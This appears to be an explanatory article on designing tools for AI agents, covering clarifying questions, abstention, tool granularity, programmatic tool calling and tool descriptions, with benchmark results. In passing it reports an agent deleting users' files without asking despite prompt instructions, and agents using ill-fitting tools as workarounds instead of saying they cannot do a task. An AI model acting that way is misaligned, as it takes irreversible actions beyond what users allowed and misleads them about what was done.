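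The agents' zero success rate when a constraint was missing is weak evidence of bad judgement, since an agent can't follow a rule that nobody has given it. In those runs, they finished the work about as often as they did with full instructions (77.5% against 77.0%), but broke the unstated rule every time they finished. Answering their questions would have raised success to only about 3%, because they rarely asked any. A user who cares about such a limit is better off putting it in the request.

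An agent can also succeed often by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. On tasks with ambiguous requests, four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those successes, the agent chose an item while at least two readings of the request were still possible, and it got an answer from the user first in only three. Under the rule above, guessing is sometimes right. With p at 0.7, roughly the success rate here, writing a draft has an expected loss of 0.6 and is still worth doing, but sending the email has an expected loss of 15.

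The number of questions a model asks isn't a good measure of its judgement either. Gulati and colleagues let three models ask freely in 100 sessions each, all with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%, far too late for questions about the goal. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, even though every one of its tasks was missing information.

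Tests of whether an agent asks at the right time are better if they include complete requests as well as vague ones. Agents trained to ask using *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. With some other methods, agents asked at a similar rate but were much worse at judging when to ask.

More reasoning alone doesn't seem to help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini and found that it asked very few questions at any setting above low. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question.

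### When no tool fits

A model may be more likely to misuse a tool that nearly fits than one that is plainly irrelevant. Suppose a user asks a calendar assistant to book lunch with Sam on Friday. The assistant has no tool for creating events, but it could use `update_event` to move an old appointment to Friday lunchtime. The calendar would then show an event at the right time, but the old appointment would be missing from its proper date and Sam would have no invitation. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does not count such workarounds as correct. To pass, the agent has to state that it can't complete the task with the tools it has.

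*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used test of tool calling that includes a simpler version of this problem. In its irrelevance tests, none of the available tools suits the request, and the model passes if it doesn't call one. These make up 1,124 of the 5,106 items in the test's fourth version, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4* documentation. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, report an average score of 80.2% for top-tier models and 62.5% for open ones. Their study covered models up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the best assistants of late 2026 may well do better.

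Those tests often use tools that have nothing to do with the request, and they don't check what the model does instead of calling one. To make the choice harder, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built *When2Call* from requests that a tool could handle. They rewrote some to leave out a required detail and others to ask for something related that the tool couldn't do. For example, a model with a tool for looking up student records might be asked for a student's grades. Each of the 3,652 test questions has one correct response, depending on the version: call the tool, ask for the missing detail, or say that the request can't be answered with the tools available. Answering directly is always wrong, because every question needs outside information.

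GPT-4o scored 83.8% on the leaderboard's irrelevance test and 61.3% on a 300-question sample from When2Call. GPT-4 Turbo scored much lower on the first test (35.6%) but slightly higher on the second (64.3%). Both models are now old, but the change in ranking shows that the two tests measure different abilities.

Training can make a model too cautious. When Ross and colleagues added training examples in which the model asks the user a question or declines, a 4-billion-parameter model's When2Call score rose from 47.8% to 67.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Training on pairs of better and worse responses made this drop in accuracy smaller, and with an 8-billion-parameter model it eliminated the drop.

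*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates impossible tasks by removing the tools that a solvable task depends on, then tests whether agents stop. People checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed that just over 94% were impossible, so an agent that kept trying on one of the others might have been right to continue.

### Tools the model doesn't need

A call can also be unnecessary because the model already knows the answer. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared models' performance with no web search, with compulsory search, and when they decided for themselves whether to search. The models had to describe 500 people, places and other things that had come up in real chats. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided for itself, searching 32% of the time. Choosing the better option for each question would have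 scored 0.94, with searches on 39% of questions. GPT-5.5 therefore searched nearly the right number of times, but often on the wrong questions. No real system could reach 0.94, because that would require knowing both results in advance.

Searching sometimes made a good answer worse. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, was already highly accurate from memory on 150 of the 500 questions, and search lowered its accuracy on 32% of those. Search improved its answers on 44% of the other 350.

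Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in school maths problems. On problems that Gemini 3 Pro could usually solve alone, access to tools cut its accuracy from 98.0% to 86.5%. On problems it usually got wrong, tools raised its accuracy from 11.9% to 62.9%. It made almost the same number of calls per problem in both groups, 0.86 and 0.88, even though tools helped in only the second. The researchers sorted the problems by the model's scores without tools, so chance probably accounts for some of both changes.

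Even a tool that the model doesn't call can affect its answers. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, with and without a related tool that couldn't answer them. For example, they paired "What is the capital of Australia?" with a tool that looked up data about places. Correct answers fell from 98.2% without a tool to 63.5% with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. It could name an anemometer without tools, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

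The effect depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available, and GPT-OSS 20B lost only about one point. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the system prompt raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, but also made models less likely to use a tool when they needed one.

Training that rewards only the outcome may encourage needless tool calls. When Zeng and colleagues also rewarded models for using fewer calls on maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model made 66.7% fewer calls and a 32-billion-parameter model made 60.7% fewer, with no loss of accuracy.

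## How much each tool should do

The calendar assistant has five small tools, but its developers could have built a single tool that finds a meeting, moves it and emails the guests. A primitive tool performs one small, general action, such as reading a file or changing an event's start time, while a task-level tool carries out a whole job. Designers disagree about which kind to give a model.

### The case for small tools

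Dan Shipper, who runs the newsletter and software company Every, argues for primitive tools in *Agent-native Architectures*, a guide he wrote with Claude. Four of the guide's five principles concern what the agent can do with these tools.

| Principle | What it requires | In a calendar app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | The agent can achieve anything the user can do with the app's own buttons and menus | If there is a button for creating events, the agent can create them too |
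| Granularity | Each tool does one small thing, and the model makes the decisions | `update_event` changes the time, and the model picks it |
| Composability | A new feature needs only a new prompt | "Every Friday, list next week's clashes and suggest what to move" |
| Emergent capability | The agent can do things nobody designed for | "What did I promise in meetings but never schedule?" |

The fifth principle is that the app should improve over time, as it saves information about the user and developers refine its prompts.

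The calendar assistant would fail the parity test in any app that lets users create events, because none of its five tools can create one. Shipper recommends checking that the agent can create, read, update and delete every kind of item in the app.

His test for granularity is whether changing the app's behaviour means editing a prompt or rewriting code. A tool called `classify_and_organize_files` has the sorting rules in its code. If the agent instead has tools for reading and moving files, a user who wants invoices sorted by client can just ask for that.

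Shipper also argues that teams can learn what users want from their requests to the agent. A request that succeeds shows that someone wanted it, and one that fails may reveal a missing tool. The team can then build for the requests that keep coming up. This is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. People who assume the agent can't do something may never ask, and a run that did the wrong thing may look like a success.

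The guide labels some of its advice as Claude's suggestions, which still need validation. They include conventions for storing data in files, ways to resume interrupted work on a phone, and rules for when an agent acting unprompted should get approval. Another suggestion takes granularity to an extreme by giving an app with 50 kinds of health data two tools instead of 50, one to list the available kinds and one to read any of them. The main principles aren't labelled this way, but Shipper describes the unlabelled advice as "tested or deeply considered", so some of it may be untested too.

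The argument for small tools has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can't foresee every request.
2. Small tools combine in ways that nobody planned.
3. The model combines them well enough.
4. So products should give the model small tools.

Developers can't foresee every request. Every's *How to Build Agent-native* (2026) describes Sparkle, an app that tidies files on a Mac. People want to keep different files, so a fixed set of buttons could never cover requests like "delete all my screenshots except the ones in Downloads". How much this matters depends on the product. If nearly everyone who uses a booking assistant wants to book, move or cancel an appointment, three good task-level tools may serve them better than a flexible set.

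Small tools combine in unplanned ways. Shipper's reading app has tools for reading files, writing files and searching the web. Given a scan of one page from a biography of Churchill, it identified the book and wrote a summary and character descriptions without spoilers past that page. A read-later app by Naveen Naidu, another Every manager, gives its agent tools to read, write and list files, which are enough for it to find themes across a user's saved articles.

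Some unplanned combinations are harmful. During development, Sparkle's agent began deleting files without asking, according to *How to Build Agent-native*. Yash Poojary, who runs Sparkle, first told it in the prompt to always ask, but it sometimes didn't when it was confident about what the user wanted. He then changed the delete tool to require confirmation as an input. This works only if the product's code gets the confirmation from the user, because if the model could fill in the input itself, the tool would be little safer than the prompt. The version that Every announced in April in *(Re(Re))Introducing Sparkle* (2026) also moves files to the Trash first, so the user can recover them.

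The most doubtful of the three premises is that the model combines small tools well enough, which varies with the model and the task. In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 126 long, repetitive tasks, such as analysing several code repositories. Using only small tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 94% and GPT-5.2 completed 87%. But the newer GPT-5.5 failed more than a fifth of the AppWorld-UL tasks even when it had all the facts it needed. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that agents' tool calls failed more often on composite tasks than on simple ones.

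Even if all three premises are true, they are a reason to give the model small tools but not to withhold larger ones. Shipper himself recommends adding some larger tools for common jobs.

### The case for tools that do a whole job

Anthropic recommends starting with a few tools for the most important tasks. Instead of `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event`, a developer might offer `schedule_event`, which finds a time when people are free and books it. For customer support, `get_customer_context` could gather a customer's details, transactions and notes in one call. The model then has fewer definitions and intermediate results to process, and ordinary code handles the steps in between.

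For the request about Jane, a developer might build a `reschedule_meeting` tool. Its inputs are the guest, the meeting's current day, a range of new dates and a note. Its code finds the meeting, picks the earliest time both people are free, moves the event and emails the note with the new time.

| | Five primitive tools | One `reschedule_meeting` tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls in the run about Jane | 4 | 1 |
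| What the model can get wrong | The contact, the event, the new time, the address, the note, or stopping too early | The guest, the day, the range of dates or the note |
| Checking that Jane is free | Needs another tool, which the model has to remember to use | The code checks every time |
| Giving Jane a reason | The model can see the clash with the board meeting | The model hasn't seen the calendar, so it has to ask the user or be vague |
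| "Swap my Thursday and Friday lunches" | Two calls to `update_event` | Fails, because neither time is free |

The task-level tool fixes the worst problem in the original run, where the model moved the meeting without knowing whether Jane could come. But it also hides the board meeting that explained the move. The developer could make the tool report any clash it finds, but would have to think of that in advance.

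The primitive tools can swap two lunches, though neither set of tools was designed for it, because `update_event` moves an event to any time, even one that is already taken. This also lets the model double-book the user by mistake.

Much of the disagreement is about which decisions belong in code. Under Shipper's rule, a larger tool should represent one action from the user's point of view. It can include mechanical checks, but the model should make any judgement. Checking whether two events overlap is mechanical, but choosing the best free time takes judgement, since the user may hate early meetings. Anthropic's `schedule_event` would do both. In a third design, a tool would return every time when both people are free, and the model would choose one.

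Each side also has a test that suits its own design. Anthropic advises developers to build tools that match their evaluation tasks, so the tools should do well on those tasks. Shipper's test is to ask an app for something within its area that nobody built a feature for. Task-level tools will often fail this test. A team choosing between the designs therefore needs to know how many of its users' real requests are unusual and how much harm a mistake would do.

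Anthropic reports that its Slack and Asana tools scored better on held-out tasks after Claude helped improve them. This result supports testing and revising tools, but it doesn't separate the effect of making each tool do more from the effects of the other changes.

### Adding larger tools as patterns emerge

A product can start with primitive tools and add task-level ones once it is clear what users ask for. Shipper gives three reasons to add one. `create_note` shows the model what counts as a note in the app, a tool can enforce a check that the model might skip, and one call is faster and cheaper than several. He would keep the primitives available for unusual requests. The calendar assistant could then use `reschedule_meeting` for Jane and `update_event` for the lunches.

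However, keeping the primitives can defeat a safeguard. If `delete_note` asks for confirmation but the agent can also run any command on the computer, it can delete the note's file directly. Shipper makes an exception for security and data integrity, and then the developer has to restrict the primitive as well.

Offering both small and composite tools also means the model has to choose between them. *CIPO* (2026) describes a way to train models to make this choice. The training returns to the first point in a run where the model faced it, picks the other option and continues from there. This improved success on several benchmarks, and the improvement didn't come simply from using composite tools more often.

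For very frequent operations, Shipper recommends going further and writing optimised code, which the agent can still start itself. *GenericAgent* (2026) indicates the possible savings, although in that study the agent wrote the code. The agent has nine primitive tools and saves what it learns from each task. The researchers gave it nine similar research tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub.

| Round | How the agent worked | Calls to the model | Tokens | Time |
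| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | From scratch | 32 | 222,203 | 7 min 30 s |
| 5 | From written instructions it had saved and refined | 7 | 35,536 | 2 min 50 s |
| 9 | With the procedure saved as code | 5 | 23,010 | 1 min 38 s |

About 94% of the token saving came before the agent turned the procedure into code. Turning it into code then cut the remaining token use by about a third. The exact figures may not apply to other work because they come from one series of similar tasks, but they are some reason to try written instructions before building a new tool.

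In SkillCraft, Chen and colleagues let models save combinations of small tools and reuse them. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 87% to 90%, and its average token use fell from 1.23 million to 0.26 million. The tasks repeat the same steps by design, so this is close to a best case. Saved combinations that relied on other saved combinations were less dependable, because an error in one spread to the rest.

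### Letting the model write a program

A model can also combine small tools by writing a program that calls them, in effect building a task-level tool for a single request. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, calls this programmatic tool calling. The product runs the program in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system. The program receives the tools' results, and the model reads only the program's final output.

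In Anthropic's example, a model must answer the question "Which team members exceeded their Q3 travel budget?" for a team of 20 people. It has one tool that lists a team's members, another that fetches one person's expenses for a quarter, and a third that looks up the budget for a job level.

With ordinary tool calls, the model fetches the list of members, makes 20 calls for expenses and looks up the budgets. It can write many of these calls at once, but every result enters its context window. Each person has 50–100 expenses, and Anthropic puts the total at more than 2,000 lines. The model then has to add up 20 long lists of numbers by reading them, which is slow and error-prone.

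With programmatic tool calling, the model could write something like this:

```
over_budget = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    expenses = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(e["amount"] for e in expenses)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        over_budget.append([person["name"], spent, limit])
print(over_budget)
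```

The program makes the same lookups and does the arithmetic exactly. The model receives only the last line's output, which lists the two or three people who went over.

The program can still be wrong. Like Anthropic's own version, it adds up every expense, so it would count a laptop as travel. A model reading the expense lines might notice the laptop, but here the model never sees them. Anthropic advises against this method when the model needs to see and reason about the intermediate results. The request about Jane needs this, because the model has to read the calendar to find out why the meeting should move.

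In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, the method cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%, so the model still failed most of the questions. The token saving is much smaller than the reduction in the travel example, where 200 KB of data shrinks to 1 KB. That example suits the method unusually well because it needs a lot of data for a very short answer.

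Later tests suggest that the benefit depends on the model. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared programs with ordinary calls on 309 items from the Berkeley leaderboard. Programs did at least as well with 11 of 14 models. With the other three, all from OpenAI, accuracy fell by 20–27 percentage points because the models wrote line breaks incorrectly, which crashed the programs. Averaged over all 14 models, programs scored 77.0% and ordinary calls 78.6%.

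Programs did better than ordinary calls on some large jobs. When a task needed 100 calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 always wrote all of them in a program but never as ordinary calls. In chains of at least 12 calls, where each depended on the one before, programs were 18.8 points more accurate. But the tools in these tests only returned the inputs they received, so the model had to work out the intermediate values itself. The results show whether models can write the right calls, but are little evidence of whether they can finish a real job.

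*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on controlling robots. When the model wrote programs, its success rate was 14% higher than when it made single tool calls, and it used 65% fewer tokens. The test limited each agent's model calls but not its actions, which favours programs because one program can contain many actions.

### What teams found when they changed their tools

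Cora, Every's email assistant, had thousands of users when Kieran Klaassen, who runs it, began redesigning it around an agent. He experimented with a separate command-line version connected to Claude Code. He found that Cora had too many tools with too much business logic in them, and that smaller, cheaper models got confused. Klaassen put the instructions for particular jobs, such as drafting a weekly summary, into separate text files called skills. Moving all the logic into the system prompt wouldn't have helped, because the prompt was already 1,200 tokens long.

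Every acknowledges that apps built this way are slower and less predictable than ordinary software, and that each request uses tokens. On some days, Cora's AI bill reached $1,500. The accounts of all four apps are useful as experience but include no measurements of how often the agents succeed.

Vercel, a cloud company, published measurements. Its agent d0 answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries in SQL. Qu's *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* describes replacing d0's specialised tools with two, one that runs SQL and one that runs any shell command. The agent used the shell to search and read the files that describe Vercel's data. According to Vercel, it queried the data itself through a read-only connection.

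| Average over five test questions | Old tools | Shell and SQL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered successfully | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Time | 274.8 s | 77.4 s |
| Tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |
| Steps | About 12 | About 7 |

Some of these numbers are inconsistent. Qu's code lists 17 old tools, so going down to two was a cut of 88%, not 80%. Token use fell by about 40%, but Qu gives 37%. He also reports that the old agent took 100 steps on the question it failed. That run alone would bring the average over five questions to at least 20 steps, so the reported average of 12 probably excludes it.

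The gain in accuracy comes from one question, which is far too little to show that the new agent is more accurate. The gain in speed is large enough to be more convincing, though five questions are still very few. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) notes that Vercel sells the products it used, and suggests that a newer model may explain part of the improvement. However, both versions of the code in Qu's account specify the same model, Claude Opus 4.5.

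The case is also weak evidence against task-level tools, because many of the old tools, such as `SearchSchema`, `JoinPathFinder` and `SyntaxValidator`, handled single steps of one fixed procedure. Vercel replaced them with a shell, which let the agent do far more than all of them together. Qu adds that this worked because the files were well organised and clearly written. He warns that with poor documentation, the agent would just produce wrong queries sooner.

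Other teams report gains from smaller sets of tools, but they changed several things at once. GitHub cut the default tools in its Copilot programming assistant from 40 to 13 and added new systems for selecting among them. Success on coding benchmarks rose by 2–5 percentage points. GenericAgent has nine tools and Claude Code has 53. Both completed the same five long tasks with the same model, but GenericAgent used 35% as many tokens. The two agents also differ in how they store memories and shorten old messages, so the number of tools may explain only part of the difference.

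A shell isn't always the best choice. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) compared agents that answered questions about GitHub issues and proposed code changes, using the same data in different forms. In the first round, an agent with a SQL tool answered every question correctly and cost $0.51. An agent with a shell got 52.7% right and cost $3.34, and one with simple file tools got 63.0%. Goyal and Vercel's engineers then found slow commands in the shell tool and five test questions with faulty expected answers. Fixing these narrowed the gap considerably.

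In the end, the most reliable agent had both SQL and a shell. It queried the database and then searched the files to check the answer, which took about twice as many tokens as SQL alone.

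## How tools are described to the model

A model can't see a tool's code, so it relies on the tool's definition to learn what the tool can do. Anthropic advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague and to spell out what they normally take for granted, such as special query formats, in-house terms and how records relate to one another.

### The parts of a definition

The table gives a poor and a better version of each part of `update_event`, the tool that moved the meeting with Jane. The result and the error message aren't in the definition, but the model also uses them to choose its next call.

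| Part | Poor version | Better version | Error the change prevents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | `update` | `calendar_update_event` | The model calls it to change a contact's details |
| Description | "Updates an event." | "Change the start time of an existing event. Does not create events, notify guests or check whether they are free." | The model moves the meeting and assumes that Jane will hear about it |
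| Input name | `event` | `event_id` | The model enters the title, "Project review" |
| Input type | `start` can be any text | `start` must be a date and time | The model enters "Tuesday afternoon" |
| Example | None | `{"event_id": "review-3", "start": "2026-12-15 14:00"}` | The model writes 2 p.m. as "02:00" |
| Result | "OK" | "Moved 'Project review' to Tuesday 15 December, 14:00" | The model moves the board meeting and doesn't notice |
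| Error message | "Error 404" | "No event has this ID. Use `calendar_list_events` to find the right one." | The model guesses another ID |

A single word in a tool's description can affect whether a call works. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* of a tool that looks up the year a scientific work was published. An agent asked about Newton's law of gravitation entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. When the description specified the "full title", the agent entered the name of Newton's book, *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, and the call worked.

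Tool names can clash when a model has tools from different services. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, found repeated tool names in about 73% of 10,831 MCP servers, which they attributed to generic names such as `read_file`. Anthropic recommends grouping tools with prefixes. An assistant connected to two project-management services could have `asana_search` and `jira_search` instead of two tools called `search`, and a service with several kinds of record could offer `asana_projects_search` and `asana_users_search`. Whether the group name came at the start or end of the tool's name made a noticeable difference in Anthropic's tests, but the better position varied by model.

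The parts of a definition must also agree with each other. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) describes a music tool whose `year` input must be a whole number, but its description gives "dontcare" as the value for including songs from any year. The model should leave the year out instead, but the description doesn't mention that option. Conflicts like this accounted for 50 of the 121 Berkeley leaderboard queries that two GPT-5.6 models both failed with the original definitions.

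### What a schema leaves open

A schema can't express everything a model needs to know about a tool's inputs. Anthropic illustrates this with `create_ticket`, a tool for filing support tickets. Its schema requires a title and allows a priority, labels, a reporter, a due date and escalation settings.

The due date can be any text, so "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" are both valid, even if the ticket system accepts only one. The reporter's ID could be `USR-12345`, plain `12345` or a long random code. The schema also marks most fields as optional without specifying when to use them, such as which tickets need the reporter's phone number, or how the escalation level should relate to the priority.

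A developer can settle these questions by adding sample calls to the definition. Anthropic gives three, shortened here:

```
{"title": "Login page returns 500 error", "priority": "critical",
 "reporter": {"id": "USR-12345", "contact": {...}},
 "due_date": "2024-11-06", "escalation": {"level": 2, ...}}

{"title": "Add dark mode support", "reporter": {"id": "USR-67890"}}

{"title": "Update API documentation"}
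```

From these, the model can infer the format of dates and IDs. It can also infer that a critical fault needs contact details and an escalation level, a feature request needs only a reporter, and an internal task needs only a title.

In an internal test that Anthropic reported in November 2025, sample calls raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, and samples should help most with complex inputs. It expects little benefit for tools with one obvious input or for familiar formats such as email addresses. Samples also use tokens, so Anthropic recommends one to five per tool, with realistic values, and only where the correct usage isn't obvious.

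An independent study, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), found no clear benefit from examples. Removing them from detailed descriptions didn't significantly reduce success in any of the five combinations of model and type of task tested. But the groups of tasks were too small to rule out a moderate effect. In web searching, for example, the model completed 10 of 55 tasks with examples and 7 without. The study also measured whether agents finished whole tasks, while Anthropic measured whether the model filled in the inputs correctly, so both findings could be right.

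### Results and error messages

Software often identifies records by long random codes, which models handle badly. Anthropic found that replacing them with meaningful names, or even with numbers counting up from 0, made Claude's retrieval noticeably more precise by reducing hallucinations. In the calendar, `list_events` could return `review-3` as an event's ID, and the product's code could convert it back to the real one.

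Shorter tool results save space in the context window but can leave out something the model needs later. Anthropic suggests giving a tool an input that lets the model choose between a concise and a detailed result. In its example, a Slack thread takes 206 tokens in detailed form and 72 in concise form, which omits the IDs. The concise form is enough for reading the messages, but the model needs the thread's ID to fetch the replies.

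If a tool cuts off a long result, it should tell the model so and suggest a narrower search. Otherwise, a model that receives only the first 20 calendar events of a busy week might conclude that Friday is free.

A useful error message makes the right response clear. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of error. A dropped connection should clear by itself, so the model can try again. If an input is wrong, the model should correct it and repeat the call. If the user lacks permission, the model should stop and tell them. A message such as "Error 404" leaves the model to work out which of these applies.

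Huang measured how much the wording of an error can matter in an experiment with 20 tools, each with one deliberate flaw in its description. A tool's score was the number of calls the model made divided by the fewest needed, so 1 was perfect, and each wrong answer counted as 25 calls. Two of the tools were identical except that only one had a rejection message that suggested a way forward. With the weaker of the two GPT-5.6 models, the tool with the suggestion scored 11.6, which means the model answered correctly in more than half of its attempts. The other tool scored 25.0, the worst possible result. This is a single pair of tools, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

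Error messages can't help when nothing appears to go wrong. The weaker model had no rejected call, refusal or retry in 54% of its wrong answers. In many such cases, a tool returns a valid number that means something other than what the user asked for, and the model reports it. To prevent this, the tool's description needs to explain what the number means.

### How teams improve definitions

When Anthropic launched Claude's web search tool, it noticed that Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to searches, which skewed the results. These searches still ran and returned pages, so they produced no errors. Anthropic fixed the problem by improving the tool's description.

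Teams can find such habits by running the agent on realistic tasks and reading the transcripts, the full records of its calls and their results. Many calls with invalid inputs suggest a description is unclear or needs examples. Many redundant calls may mean the tool returns too little at a time. Anthropic also recommends having the agent explain its choices, but warns that what the agent leaves out of its explanations can matter more than what it includes.

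The model can then help with the edits. Anthropic's developers paste transcripts into Claude Code, which can revise many tools at once and keep their descriptions consistent. Most of the advice in the company's guide came from repeatedly doing this with its internal tools.

A tool definition revised against a fixed set of tasks can overfit, meaning that it works for those tasks but not for others. Suppose every test task involved moving a meeting to a later date. With the description "Postpone an event", the model would pass every test but might not use the tool to move a meeting earlier. Teams guard against this with a held-out set of tasks, which they use only to check the finished version.

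Anthropic used held-out tasks like these to measure the gains it reports for its Slack and Asana tools over versions written by people. The company also credits precise changes to tool descriptions for the older model Claude Sonnet 3.5's then-record score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults.

*DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process of revising tool definitions. The system runs an agent, gives transcripts of its failed runs to a model that adds, removes or rewrites parts of each definition, and keeps the version that does best on separate validation tasks. On 74 tools, the revised definitions nearly doubled the success rate achieved with the originals. The process took about 13 minutes per tool.

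A model that rewrites a tool's definition needs evidence of how the tool behaves. In Huang's experiment, rewriting from the schema alone closed only 1% of the gap between the flawed description's score and a perfect one, which is indistinguishable from no effect. A single rewrite based on all the training transcripts closed 33%. Accurate descriptions written by hand closed about 98%, so it's worth asking someone who knows the tool's rules to write them down. Guo and colleagues trained a model to improve descriptions from schemas alone, and acknowledge that it may sometimes invent limits the tool doesn't have.

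Small improvements can easily be due to chance. When Huang tested the weaker model repeatedly with identical descriptions, about one comparison in eight appeared to show an improvement by a common standard. Teams therefore need to repeat their tests before trusting a small improvement.

Developers who change one tool's description also need to retest the other tools. In one case, a model corrected a flawed description by adding an accurate sentence about permissions. The agent then began sending some calls to a similar tool, though never more than 3% in any test. This did not happen in 2,064 sessions with the flawed originals or the hand-written descriptions.

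### Public tools and newer models

Most public definitions fall well short of this advice, even when they contain no promotional wording or hidden instructions. Hasan and colleagues had three models rate the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers on six qualities, including purpose, guidance on when to use the tool, and limitations. The researchers found at least one flaw in 97.1% of the descriptions. The standard is strict, since a missing example counts as a flaw, but 56% of the descriptions didn't make the tool's purpose clear. Descriptions from official servers were no better than those from servers run by volunteers. For example, PayPal described its invoice tool only as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

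Wang and colleagues also compared descriptions with the tools' code. They found 3,449 cases where a description gave the wrong meaning for an input and 3,093 where it didn't explain what the tool returned. Both groups collected their servers in 2025, so public definitions may have improved since.

Hasan and colleagues rewrote flawed tool descriptions to make them fuller, then tested four models on six types of task. The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task type. The median number of steps rose by 67%, which would make an agent slower and more expensive.

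That increase in steps may be partly an artefact, because for three of the models the researchers compared their results with figures from an earlier study. They ran the fourth model themselves with both sets of descriptions, and its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2% while its steps fell by 26%. However, they gave that model shorter descriptions to fit its context window, so length may also have affected its results.

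The best content for a description depends on the model. Lu and colleagues added or removed one kind of information at a time and found that the success rate changed by 6.34 percentage points on average. In data-analysis tasks, 12 of the 17 kinds of information affected the three models differently. For example, removing the labels that marked inputs as optional made GPT-4o and GLM-5 worse but improved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 7.5 points. A team that switches models should therefore test its tool definitions again.

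Better models may gain less from rewritten tool descriptions. Guo and colleagues' rewrites raised GPT-4.1's success rate on multi-step requests from 33.5% to 44.6%. On the Berkeley leaderboard, they improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 by up to 2.4 points and Gemini 3 Pro by up to 1.4. This evidence is indirect because the tests differ, and the leaderboard may leave less room for improvement.

Huang's results are more direct evidence about 2026 models. The stronger GPT-5.6 model came close to the fewest possible calls on only 4 of the 20 tools with flawed descriptions. This probably overstates the problem for ordinary tools, because Huang deliberately chose rules that a competent engineer wouldn't guess. On the leaderboard, the same model answered 62% of the queries tested with the original definitions.

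But real tools do have rules like these. One benchmark for customer-service agents has an order lookup tool whose description includes a warning that order IDs start with "#". With the warning, the agent scored 1, meaning it made only the minimum number of calls. When Huang deleted the warning and its example, the score rose to 17.4. Models released since GPT-5.6 may be better at guessing such rules or working them out from errors. But if a wrong guess produces a plausible result instead of an error, even a very capable model may be unable to detect the mistake.

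## Finding the right tool among hundreds

The calendar assistant's five definitions fit easily in its prompt. But if the user connects a chat service, a code repository and a customer database, the assistant could have hundreds of tools. Their definitions fill up the context window, and the model has more tools that it could confuse with each other. Merging small tools into larger ones can reduce both problems, but the product's developers don't control how many tools outside services offer.

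### The space that definitions take

Anthropic counted the tokens in the tool definitions of five services that a software team might connect.

| Service | Used for | Tools | Tokens (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | Storing code | 35 | 26,000 |
| Slack | Chat | 11 | 21,000 |
| Sentry | Error reports | 5 | 3,000 |
| Grafana | Performance charts | 5 | 3,000 |
| Splunk | Searching logs | 2 | 2,000 |
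| Total | | 58 | 55,000 |

Together, the tool definitions take up over a quarter of a 200,000-token context window before the user has typed anything. Slack's definitions average about 1,900 tokens each and GitHub's about 740, so the number of tools is only a rough guide to the space they need. Jira, a project tracker, would add another 17,000 tokens. Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens.

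Some newer models have much larger context windows. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, can read up to a million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, so the same 58 definitions would fill 5.5% of its window. The largest catalogues still don't fit. Arcade, a company that connects business agents to apps, offers about 8,200 tools. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) puts the definitions of those tools at 1.76 million tokens.

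Tool definitions that fit in the context window still cost money, because the model processes them again at every step of the agent loop. Over ten steps, 55,000 tokens of definitions add up to 550,000. With prompt caching, providers store the work done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charge about a tenth of the usual price to reuse it. The ten steps then cost roughly as much as 105,000 tokens at full price, but the definitions still take up the same space in the context window.

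### Choosing among more tools

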